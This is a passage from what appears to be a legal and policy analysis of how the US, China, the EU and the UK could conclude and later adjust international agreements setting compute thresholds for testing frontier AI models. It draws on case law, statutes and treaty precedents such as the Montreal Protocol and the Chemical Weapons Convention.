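The president's authority to make a sole executive agreement must come from the Constitution. The State Department lists four sources: the president's authority to represent the nation abroad, to recognise foreign governments, to command the armed forces and to see that the laws are faithfully executed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department has recently cited the president's constitutional authority alone for agreements including a security agreement with Ukraine. Courts have said little about how far this power extends, mostly in disputes about money.

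Two leading cases arose from the agreement by which Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union in November 1933. In return, the Soviet Union assigned to the United States its claims to the American assets of Russian companies it had nationalised. The New York banker August Belmont had held a deposit for one of these companies. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could claim the money under the agreement, although the Senate had not voted on it and New York's public policy opposed confiscation. In *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Court applied the same rule to the assets of a Russian insurer and said that such agreements have a "similar dignity" to treaties. Both rulings depended heavily on the president's power to recognise foreign governments, and a president has no comparable power over how an American company uses its own computers.

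In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a case that involved no foreign agreement, the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman had no power to seize most of the country's steel mills, which he had done to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Later courts adopted this as their test. A sole executive agreement capping private training runs would be in the uncertain category at best. If Congress passed a law against such caps, the president would almost certainly lose in court.

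A federal appeals court decided a closer case, *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.*, in 1953. Canada had promised the executive that it would restrict its exporters from selling seed potatoes as food in the United States. The court refused to enforce the deal because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress had set a different procedure for limiting farm imports. A cap on AI training would also regulate commerce.

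The best precedent for a president acting without clear authority from Congress is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Tehran, the United States had agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, objected because it said Iran owed it about $3.4 million. The Supreme Court found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allowed the president to transfer frozen Iranian assets but did not authorise him to suspend the lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had passed related laws and had long accepted presidents settling foreign claims. Presidents have no similar history of limiting private research through executive agreements.

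In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs, but President Bill Clinton had agreed with Germany on a compensation fund and promised to discourage lawsuits. The Court ruled five to four that the law interfered with the president's policy, although the agreement did not expressly override state law. Developers could use this ruling against California's AI law if an executive agreement set a more lenient national approach. The agreement could then remove safeguards even if it was meant to add them, unless the drafters specified that stricter state laws would remain in force.

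The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not told of their right to consular help, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation but held that neither the judgment nor Bush's instruction bound Texas, which executed José Medellín that August. A developer could likewise ignore a training limit that only the president had promised.

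A president acting alone can more safely promise what he already controls. He can commit the armed forces to keeping a human involved in certain decisions, federal agencies to warning a foreign government of incidents, and federal laboratories to sharing test methods. To limit what private developers train, he will need a statute.

### Whether existing statutes could support a training limit

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive the most flexibility. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of chips, software and technical knowledge, and its rules are exempt from most of the usual public consultation. In January 2025 it used this power to restrict exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, if they were unpublished and the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That May, under a new president, the department announced that it would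 rescind the rule. Congress did not vote on either decision.

But a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. Under an agreement based on this Act, the president could deny chips to foreign developers that ignored a training limit but could not impose that limit on the company in Texas.

IEEPA lets the president block or prohibit transactions during a declared emergency. The emergency must involve a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. This could cover a Chinese company renting an American data centre. The Act is poorly suited to restricting an American developer's own training run, although government lawyers might point to foreign investors or suppliers as the foreign interest. The Act also exempts "information or informational materials", and developers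 would argue that this includes model weights.

In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act's provisions on gathering industrial information to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Those provisions don't let a president forbid training. The Act also lets the president allocate materials and services for national defence, possibly including computing power, but he can control the civilian market for a material only if it is scarce and essential to defence, and an agreed safety limit doesn't make chips scarce. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

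The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, is even less suited to the task. It tests models that developers volunteer. Its work could support an agreement to exchange testing methods, but its mandate to develop voluntary standards gives it no power to stop a training run. If the centre negotiated with a foreign counterpart, it would also be subject to a departmental order that directs unit heads to inform the General Counsel, as early as possible, of the legal authority for a planned negotiation.

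### The tariff ruling and the limits of delegated power

Government lawyers might still try to read a training limit into one of these laws, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* makes that riskier. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices held that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" importation. The majority answered that Congress treats regulating and taxing as separate powers, and is explicit when it delegates tariff powers. The majority also dismissed Trump's reliance on *Dames & Moore*, which it called "exceedingly narrow".

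The holding leaves some room for an AI limit. IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions, and a ban on a training run raises no revenue. The Court said it was not defining the full extent of the power to regulate imports.

Another part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion is more threatening, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined it. The three applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. Using a statute from 1950 or 1977 to cap AI training would be an obvious candidate for the doctrine, because no president has read the laws that way and the companies affected are among the most valuable in the world.

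The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) describes how the other justices divided. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that the doctrine should not extend to a foreign affairs statute such as IEEPA. Roberts replied that this made little sense for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that those three had often read broad regulatory statutes generously.

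It is therefore hard to predict how the justices would vote on a training limit that carried out an international agreement. Six of them might consider it without the doctrine's presumption against the president. They would still have to find the power in a statute's text, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The export control statute would probably support limits on exporting chips and weights, but no existing law offers a secure basis for a general limit on domestic training.

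For adjustable commitments, the most important part of Roberts's opinion may be his objection that the government's reading left the president free to make "a dizzying array of modifications at will". Trump had raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent. By contrast, another trade law limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days.

An AI statute could avoid this criticism by expressly authorizing the executive to limit training, setting the highest and lowest thresholds it may choose, and listing the findings it must make before changing a threshold. The Court still accepts broad delegations if Congress gives adequate guidance, as in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

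The tariff case also shows what other governments risk when the American side of a deal rests on a weak legal basis. The US government had told the Supreme Court that international agreements that relied on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. The ruling removed the tariffs that had given other countries a reason to sign. A US court could likewise strike down an American limit on AI after another country had restrained its own developers in exchange for it.

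### The Paris Agreement as a worked example

Barack Obama accepted the Paris Agreement on climate change in September 2016 without a vote in Congress. Negotiators had written the agreement so that a president could do this. When the Senate consented to the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee said that any later agreement with binding emissions targets would also need the Senate's consent. The Paris Agreement therefore makes the procedure binding but not the targets. Each party "shall" prepare a national target, submit a new one every five years and report on its emissions, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to reach it.

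The distinction between binding and non-binding terms was nearly lost on the last day of the Paris climate conference in December 2015. American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions targets, where earlier drafts had said "should". The secretariat read out the change back to "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the text.

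The targets have been easy to adjust. Obama promised to cut American emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. In 2021 Biden promised a cut of 50 to 52 percent by 2030. Neither target needed a vote in Congress or the consent of another party.

Domestic law was a greater obstacle. In February 2016, the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, Obama's main policy for power stations. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that the Clean Air Act did not authorise a rule of that scope. The United States could lose one of its main means of reaching the target and still not breach the agreement.

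The president also decided whether to leave and rejoin the Paris Agreement. Trump announced his intention to leave in June 2017, but a party can't give notice during its first three years, and notice takes a year to take effect. The United States left on 4 November 2020. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and membership resumed on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The three-year bar had expired, so the second exit took only a year. In January 2026 he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention itself. Once that takes effect, a later president will have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's original consent would still be enough.

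An AI agreement could copy this division. It could oblige each government to publish the compute threshold above which it wants models tested, review that threshold every year, and report which tests its agencies know about, while letting each government choose its own threshold. A president has a plausible case for accepting these duties on his own authority because they fall on his own officials, though he would have no earlier treaty like the climate convention to rely on. The other parties would gain reliable information about American policy, but they would have no legal complaint if the threshold was too high or if developers ignored it.

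### What the president must tell Congress

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the executive agreements that the Senate has not considered as treaties. For fifty years it did not cover non-binding deals, and Mulligan noted in 2018 that no general law required the executive to tell Congress about them. According to Bradley's *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, Congress extended the Act to some non-binding deals in December 2022, effective September 2023.

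Every month, the secretary must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of each agreement finalised in the previous month, with a detailed description of the legal authority for it. Congress therefore sees signed agreements that are not yet in force, while it can still pass a law against them. The department must also publish the text of most agreements within 120 days after they take effect.

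A non-binding instrument with a foreign government or other foreign body qualifies for these reports if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of one of the foreign affairs committees asks for it in writing. To judge the impact, officials consider whether the instrument affects the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States, requires changes to US law, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, matters to relations with another country, or interests Congress or the public. The Congressional Research Service cites an April 2025 written request from the senior Democrat on the Senate committee about the detention of deportees in El Salvador. The secretary later submitted the diplomatic notes.

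A written promise to other governments that American developers will test their models would almost certainly qualify, but some of the AI deals of 2026 might not. The White House Accord, for example, has no foreign participant. The Act also exempts non-binding instruments made or carried out under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which could cover the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. The Act requires officials to put oral agreements into writing, but apparently only binding ones, so the presidents may have left Congress no text to read.

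The department has also done little to explain its authority, though it has a duty to do so. For every non-binding instrument it published through July 2026, it cited only the president's constitutional power to represent the nation in foreign affairs. Those instruments included an understanding on responsible military use of AI and a memorandum with Iran signed in June 2026. That month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, made seven recommendations, including that the department report faster and more completely. The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online legal magazine, has sued over late and missing publications. On 31 August 2026, a federal court allowed most of that case to proceed.

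### Disclosure and consent

Disclosing an agreement to Congress does not mean that Congress has approved it. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith found that for many years the executive did not even disclose agreements reliably. For *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), they used a freedom-of-information lawsuit to obtain records of thousands of agreements reported to Congress. Officials had reported many agreements late or not at all, and sometimes cited inadequate legal authority or none. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), the same scholars found that non-binding agreements had become more common and more important, while the executive kept no central record of them. Their work on transparency helped bring about the 2022 amendments.

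Even with better reports, critics would still object that an executive agreement binds the country without the consent of the Senate majority that an Article II treaty needs. This concern is serious for AI because a training limit could cost companies billions of dollars, and a promise to share test results could give away security secrets. People affected by such decisions can reasonably expect their representatives to vote on them.

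Defenders reply that Congress has consented to most executive agreements by passing the statutes behind them. Hathaway herself argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that agreements approved by both houses are usually more democratic than Article II treaties, because the House of Representatives also votes and a small minority can't block them. Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, and they could come from seventeen states with less than a tenth of the country's population. Defenders of sole executive agreements add that Congress can deny an agreement funding or pass a law that overrides it domestically.

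The first reply is convincing when Congress has voted on the kind of commitment in question, but much weaker when the executive relies on a 1977 emergency law that Congress could not have written with AI training in mind. The president's veto also limits Congress's power to override an agreement. A new statute modelled on the CLOUD Act would answer most of the objection. Both houses would vote once on the commitments' purpose and outer limits, and the executive could then adjust the thresholds within those limits.

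## What the governments of China, the EU and the UK can agree without a parliamentary vote

A statute of that kind would let an American president accept a new threshold in about three months. That speed would be of limited use if another party needed a year to accept the same change. China, the EU and the UK have different rules on who may conclude an agreement and who may later change it.

### China: three levels of approval

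China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties divides binding agreements by who must approve them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members and legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions, decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The State Council, China's cabinet, approves a second group. Ministries may sign agreements in their own names on matters within their powers, and need only register them with the foreign ministry afterwards.

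Article 7 lists what counts as important:

- friendship treaties, peace treaties and other political treaties
- agreements on territory and borders
- agreements on extradition and judicial assistance
- agreements that conflict with Chinese law
- agreements that the parties themselves have decided to make subject to ratification
- "other" agreements that need ratification

The treaties recently sent to the Standing Committee closely match the list. In April 2026 the committee received a friendship treaty with five Central Asian countries and a judicial assistance treaty with Azerbaijan, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature mulls draft social assistance law, revision to Agriculture Law* (2026). In August it received an extradition treaty with Hungary. Trade and technology aren't on the list, but its last item is open-ended. When China joined the World Trade Organization, for example,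 it told the other members that the WTO Agreement was an important agreement that needed the committee's approval.

State Council measures that took effect in January 2023 list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Officials must also report any treaty that touches vital national interests, including economic and security interests, to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes it. A treaty limiting what China's leading AI companies may train would very likely touch those interests.

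A treaty's drafters have some influence over which Chinese body decides. If the treaty requires states to join by ratification, the Standing Committee must vote. If a multilateral treaty lets states join by "acceptance", Article 12 of the 1990 law gives the decision to the State Council. That route is less secure if the treaty conflicts with an existing Chinese law, because Article 7 reserves such treaties for the Standing Committee and Article 12 doesn't specify which rule prevails.

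A Standing Committee vote is unlikely to be a political obstacle once the leadership wants the treaty. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022), the committee must uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, reports that the committee decided on the ratification of nine treaties and important agreements in 2025. The vote mainly adds delay. The committee normally meets every two months, as it did in late April, late June and late August 2026, and it must receive the paperwork beforehand. According to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022), the foreign ministry must also ask the governments of Hong Kong and Macao for comments if the treaty is multilateral.

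### How China accepts a later change

Under Article 19 of the 1990 law, an amendment follows broadly the same procedure as the original agreement. The State Council can therefore approve changes to an agreement it approved, but changes to one that the Standing Committee ratified would normally go back to the committee.

The law doesn't specify whether this also covers an adjustment. The Standing Committee arguably consented to later adjustments when it ratified the clause that allows them, but China has not always been willing to treat changes to a technical list this way. In May 2009, the parties to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, added nine substances to its lists. The change bound most parties in August 2010, but China had declared, as the convention allows, that such changes would bind it only after it ratified them. The Standing Committee approved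 the nine substances in August 2013, and they became binding on China in March 2014.

An AI treaty could leave out that option if China would still join. It would also help if the Standing Committee's decision to ratify named the body that may accept adjustments and the range it may accept.

Chinese negotiators also have little room to improvise. If the talks produce a major change to a Chinese draft that the State Council has approved, the revised draft must go back to the Council. A delegation with approval for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP probably couldn't accept 10²⁵ during the talks. The other governments should therefore circulate the figures they are considering well before the meeting.

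### Which Chinese ministries would have to agree

A Chinese ministry could in theory sign an AI agreement in its own name, which would be the fastest binding route, but Article 5 requires it to take the agreement to the State Council if it involves a major issue or another ministry's powers. An agreement on a compute threshold would almost certainly involve both, because China has no single regulator for frontier AI.

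Asia Society describes how China divides authority over AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers generative AI services and requires security assessments from large language model developers, so it is the obvious body to enforce a testing rule. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles technical standards, which would probably include how to count a model's training compute. The National Development and Reform Commission plans data centres, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The Ministry of Public Security polices network security and cybercrime, while the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence risks. The armed forces have their own chain of command for military AI.

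Foreign governments do not usually meet any of these bodies. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others. The commerce ministry, which held the first round of the 2026 dialogue with the United States, can affect AI companies through export controls, but the planning commission can overrule it in sensitive cases.

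The officials who could settle a disagreement are more senior and also have separate responsibilities. Cai Qi, President Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the CAC through a Party commission. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy, and Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees trade negotiations with the United States. Under the formal rules, the State Council could accept a lower threshold in a day, but the ministries might take months to agree on what to recommend.

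### Chinese texts without legal force

The 1990 law covers treaties, agreements and "other instruments of the nature of a treaty or agreement". A text that creates no legal obligations falls outside it, so the law doesn't require the Standing Committee or the State Council to approve it. Chinese ministries sign many documents that are less than formal treaties. Chang (2024), in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements*, counts as many as 64 documents from Xi's visit to France, Serbia and Hungary in May 2024, including agreements, memorandums and letters of intent between ministries.

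If a memorandum on AI contained firm duties, Chinese officials could still treat it as an agreement and send it through the procedure above. A drafter who wants to avoid this should have the Chinese side confirm in writing that the 1990 law does not cover the text.

### The EU: one vote by Parliament, then the Council

The EU makes treaties in its own name. The Commission, its executive, usually negotiates them. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, authorises the negotiations, signature and conclusion of each treaty. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out these steps and when the European Parliament must consent.

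The European Parliament can veto several kinds of international agreement. The most relevant are agreements in fields where Parliament and the Council legislate together under the EU's ordinary procedure, and agreements that set up an institutional framework, such as a standing committee of the parties with its own powers. The EU passed its AI Act under the ordinary procedure, so a binding agreement on testing frontier models would need Parliament's consent. The Council only has to consult Parliament on most other agreements, and it doesn't have to consult Parliament on agreements exclusively about foreign and security policy.

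National parliaments may also have a say. If an agreement covers matters that the member states still control, they usually join it alongside the EU, each following its own constitutional procedure. If the agreement could affect common EU rules, the EU has exclusive power to conclude it, and the member states don't need to join. The AI Act probably gives the EU this power over agreements on testing commercial models. The Act doesn't apply to military systems, so a treaty on human control of military AI could require up to 27 national procedures.

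Later changes to a treaty are much easier to agree. Under Article 218(9), the Council decides what position the EU will take when a body set up by a treaty is about to adopt a decision with legal effects. The Commission proposes the position, and the Council normally adopts it by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Parliament must be kept informed but has no vote. This procedure can't be used to change the treaty's institutional framework. For example, the Council could use it to accept a lower compute threshold, but not to give the treaty's committee a new power to inspect developers.

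Article 218(7) is faster still because it lets the Council, when concluding an agreement, authorise the negotiator (usually the Commission) to approve later modifications on the EU's behalf. The agreement itself must provide for a simplified procedure or a body that can make the changes. The Council did this for the EU's trade agreement with South Korea, authorising the Commission to approve changes to the list of protected food and drink names.

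The Council may attach conditions to the authorisation. For an AI treaty, it could let the Commission accept any threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, provided that a committee of national experts had seen the proposal. The member governments would have to trust the Commission with an economically important decision, and some would probably insist on a narrow range.

### Why the Commission can't sign a non-binding deal alone

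The European Commission has tried several times to make arrangements with other countries on its own authority. In 1991 it signed an agreement with the United States to cooperate in enforcing competition law. France sued, and in 1994 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had no power to conclude the agreement. The agreement was binding, so the ruling left open whether the Commission could sign non-binding ones.

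France brought another case over guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had negotiated with American officials. The Court dismissed the case in 2004 but warned that the fact that a text is non-binding does not by itself give the Commission the power to adopt it.

The Court went further in *Council v Commission* (2016). Switzerland had agreed in a non-binding memorandum to contribute money to newer EU members, and the Commission signed an addendum extending this to Croatia. The Council had authorised the negotiations but had not approved the result. The Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign. It reasoned that accepting such a deal means weighing the EU's interests in its relations with another country, which is policy-making and therefore belongs to the Council. (The Court kept the addendum in effect until the Council could replace the decision, so Croatia didn't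 lose the money.)

The Commission can still agree to some technical cooperation on its own. In November 2024 its AI Office made an administrative arrangement with Singapore on AI safety, including information exchange and joint testing. A political commitment to have developers test models above an agreed threshold would be much more like the Swiss deal, so the Commission would probably need the Council's approval.

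The Council may also have to decide the EU's position on a non-binding recommendation. *Germany v Council* (2014) concerned winemaking recommendations from an international organisation that the EU had not joined. The Court held that Article 218(9) applied because EU wine law incorporated the recommendations, which gave them legal effects. If EU law adopted whatever compute threshold an international AI body recommended, the Council would probably have to approve the EU's position before the body changed its recommendation.

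### The UK: a right to object

British ministers negotiate and conclude treaties under the royal prerogative, powers that the government holds without a statute. Parliament doesn't vote to approve a treaty, but it can object under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010.

Under section 20, a minister must publish a treaty and lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Only days on which both Houses sit count. This usually takes five or six weeks, but the summer and autumn breaks can stretch it to about three months. If neither House passes a resolution against the treaty in that time, the government may ratify it. If the Commons objects, the minister can lay a statement explaining why the treaty should still be ratified, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can object again each time, so it could block a treaty indefinitely. If only the Lords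 object, the minister can ratify the treaty after laying a statement.

In January 2024, the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify a treaty to send asylum seekers from Britain to Rwanda until the promised protections were in place. The government ratified it that April anyway. The Commons never passed a resolution against ratifying a treaty in the first fourteen years of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and MPs have no guarantee of a debate.

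Section 22 lets a minister skip the wait in exceptional cases. The minister must still lay the treaty and an explanation before Parliament, either before ratification or as soon as practicable afterwards. This might help after a serious AI incident, but it would be hard to defend as the normal way to change a threshold.

The definitions in section 25 of the Act matter most for an adjustable agreement. A decision made under a treaty doesn't count as a treaty unless it amends or replaces all or part of that treaty. Lowering a threshold written in the treaty's annex would probably be an amendment. But the 21-day rule applies only when Britain has to ratify something, so it wouldn't apply if the treaty made the new threshold binding as soon as a committee of the parties adopted it.

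A drafter can accidentally remove this advantage. Under the Act, ratification includes sending a notice that domestic procedures are complete, which many treaties ask of each party as a formality. If an adjustment clause required this notice, every new threshold would have to wait 21 sitting days in the UK Parliament.

Britain and the EU have already made a major change through a treaty committee. On 27 February 2023 they announced the Windsor Framework, which revised the trading rules for Northern Ireland in the Brexit withdrawal treaty. The Council adopted the EU's position under Article 218(9) on 21 March, and the joint committee adopted the changes on 24 March. Britain didn't have to ratify them, so the 21-day rule did not apply. MPs voted on 22 March, but only on domestic regulations that implemented one part of the deal. Few adjustments to a compute threshold would be as complicated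 or as controversial, so four weeks is a reasonable estimate of how long these two parties would need when the politics are favourable.

Memorandums of understanding are simpler still, because they aren't treaties under the Act and no statute requires ministers to publish them or show them to Parliament. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary and the American commerce secretary signed one under which their governments' AI safety institutes would jointly develop tests for advanced models. Committees in both Houses have complained that ministers can use memorandums to avoid scrutiny. The Lords committee on international agreements criticised several examples, including the first version of the Rwanda scheme in 2022.

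British ministers can't use either kind of agreement to change domestic law, including developers' legal duties. The Supreme Court confirmed this limit on the prerogative in the first *Miller* case (2017), which was about leaving the EU.

### The four governments compared

| | United States | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which binding agreements need the legislature? | Those beyond the president's own powers and existing statutes | "Important agreements", including any that the parties make subject to ratification | Those in fields of ordinary EU legislation, among others | None needs a vote, but either House can object to one that needs ratification |
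| What can the executive conclude alone? | Agreements within those powers and statutes | Other agreements, through the State Council or a ministry | Other agreements, if the Council approves | Agreements that bind on signature |
| Who can accept a later change? | The president, if a statute or the original treaty allows it | Normally the body that approved the original | The Council, or the Commission if the Council has authorised it | A minister, after 21 sitting days if the change needs ratification |
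| Who approves a non-binding text? | The president or an agency | The leadership or a ministry | The Council, for political commitments | A minister |

Suppose the four governments have all made the testing promise with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and now agree to lower it to 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act already uses that lower threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. How long each government needs to make the change depends on the kind of document that contains its original promise.

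| | Non-binding text | Treaty with an adjustment clause, if well prepared | The same treaty, if badly prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At once | At once, or after any notice period in the statute | After a new vote in Congress |
| China | At once, if the leadership has approved the figure | When the State Council decides | After a Standing Committee session, and possibly years later |
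| EU | When the Council approves, probably within weeks | At once, through the Commission | When the Council adopts a position, probably within weeks |
| UK | At once | At once | After 21 sitting days |

The EU is the only one of the four that needs a formal collective decision to accept the change under a non-binding agreement. Under a well-prepared treaty, the Commission could accept the same change without going back to the Council, so the EU might move faster with a treaty. A treaty carries much more risk of delay for the United States and China, because a poorly worded approval could mean that every new threshold has to go back to Congress or the Standing Committee.

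Each government has to prepare for later adjustments when it joins the treaty. The American statute must authorise them, and China's ratification decision should name the State Council as the body that accepts them. The Council of the EU has to include an authorisation under Article 218(7) when it concludes the treaty. Britain needs only an adjustment clause that doesn't require notice that domestic procedures are complete. If one of the four can't arrange this, the others could still lower their thresholds through a non-binding text while they wait, since they would be free to test more models than the treaty requires.

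## Writing a treaty so that its limits can be adjusted

These preparations help only if the treaty contains a procedure for adjusting its limits. Without one, the default rules in the Vienna Convention apply, and a change binds only the states that accept it. If the treaty lets two thirds of the parties lower a limit for everyone, each state that ratifies it agrees in advance to any limit later adopted that way.

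### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The science was still developing, so the negotiators started with a modest limit (developed countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998) and included Article 2(9), which lets the parties adjust the limit later.

An adjustment under Article 2(9) goes through four steps.

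1. Panels of experts review the science, the substitutes and the costs at least every four years. The parties must base adjustments on these reviews.
2. A party proposes a change, and the Protocol's secretariat sends it to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If it can't, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.
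4. The UN Secretary-General notifies every party. Six months later the adjustment binds all of them, unless the meeting chose another date.

A party that votes against an adjustment is still bound by it unless it leaves the Protocol. The parties have so far adopted adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably makes holding out less attractive. Under the original voting rule, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' combined consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured large economies. A 1990 amendment replaced this requirement with the double majority.

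The parties to the Montreal Protocol can only adjust the limits on chemicals that it already covers. To control a new chemical, they have to amend the Protocol. In London in June 1990, they adjusted the limit on CFCs from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and amended the Protocol to cover more chemicals, including a common solvent. The adjustment took effect for every party in March 1991, while the amendment took effect in August 1992 and only for the states that had ratified it. In November 1992 the parties adjusted the CFC deadline again, to 1996. The US Senate had consented to the Protocol by 83 votes to none in March 1988, and it didn't vote on either adjustment.

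The most recent amendment took much longer. Manufacturers had replaced many ozone-destroying gases with HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. On 15 October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down. It entered into force on 1 January 2019 for the states that had ratified it. President Biden sent it to the Senate in November 2021, and the Senate consented by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022, almost six years after its adoption. The states that have ratified the amendment can now tighten the HFC schedule by adjustment.

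### Silence as acceptance: ship safety

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, or SOLAS. Under its 1960 version, an amendment needed express acceptance from two thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force. The negotiators of the 1974 version therefore switched to tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline.

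A committee open to all parties can now adopt technical amendments by a two-thirds vote. An amendment counts as accepted after a set period of at least a year, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into force six months later for every party that hasn't objected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which took effect in July 2004.

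Changing the default made a large difference. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) reports that governments have amended the 1974 convention 58 times, and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times.

Tacit acceptance becomes contentious when the change is more than technical. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization considered putting a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions by amending an annex to MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships that also uses tacit acceptance. The United States opposed the measure and wanted it to take effect only for states that expressly accepted it. The members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

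### Opting out: the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations require countries to detect and report disease outbreaks. The World Health Assembly, in which every member of the World Health Organization has a vote, can amend them by a simple majority. An amendment then binds every member that does not opt out by rejecting it before a deadline. Unlike under SOLAS, no number of rejections can stop an amendment for everyone.

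The Assembly adopted a package of amendments on 1 June 2024, including a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The WHO formally notified its members on 19 September, which gave them ten months to reject the package. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States had rejected it. The amendments took effect for most other members that September.

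Congress did not vote on the rejection. If an AI treaty had an opt-out of this kind, a president could use it to exempt American developers from a lower threshold, and the other parties would still have to apply that threshold to their own developers.

Opt-outs can also leave the parties to a treaty bound by different rules. Under the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, for example, states can decline to be bound by later additions to its lists. Bélanger and Morin found that Australia had accepted none of 20 added substances, India eight and China eleven.

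### Changing the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has annexes that list chemicals and set out how inspections work. To amend the Convention itself, the parties must hold a special conference, no party may vote against the change, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Technical changes to most parts of the annexes are much easier. A party proposes one, the head of the treaty's secretariat evaluates it, and the 41-member Executive Council decides whether to recommend it. If no party objects within 90 days of the recommendation, the change is approved. If any party objects, the change goes to the conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after they are notified of the approval.

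The parties first changed the lists of chemicals after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents that October, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference adopted a version of each by consensus in November 2019, and both took effect in June 2020. The process took about twenty months from the first proposal, even though the procedure was simplified and governments were responding to a recent attack.

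The drafters excluded some annex provisions from this procedure. The rules on challenge inspections, in which one party demands a search of a site in another party's territory, can change only by full amendment.

| Change | Who decides | Majority | Delay | Can a state escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
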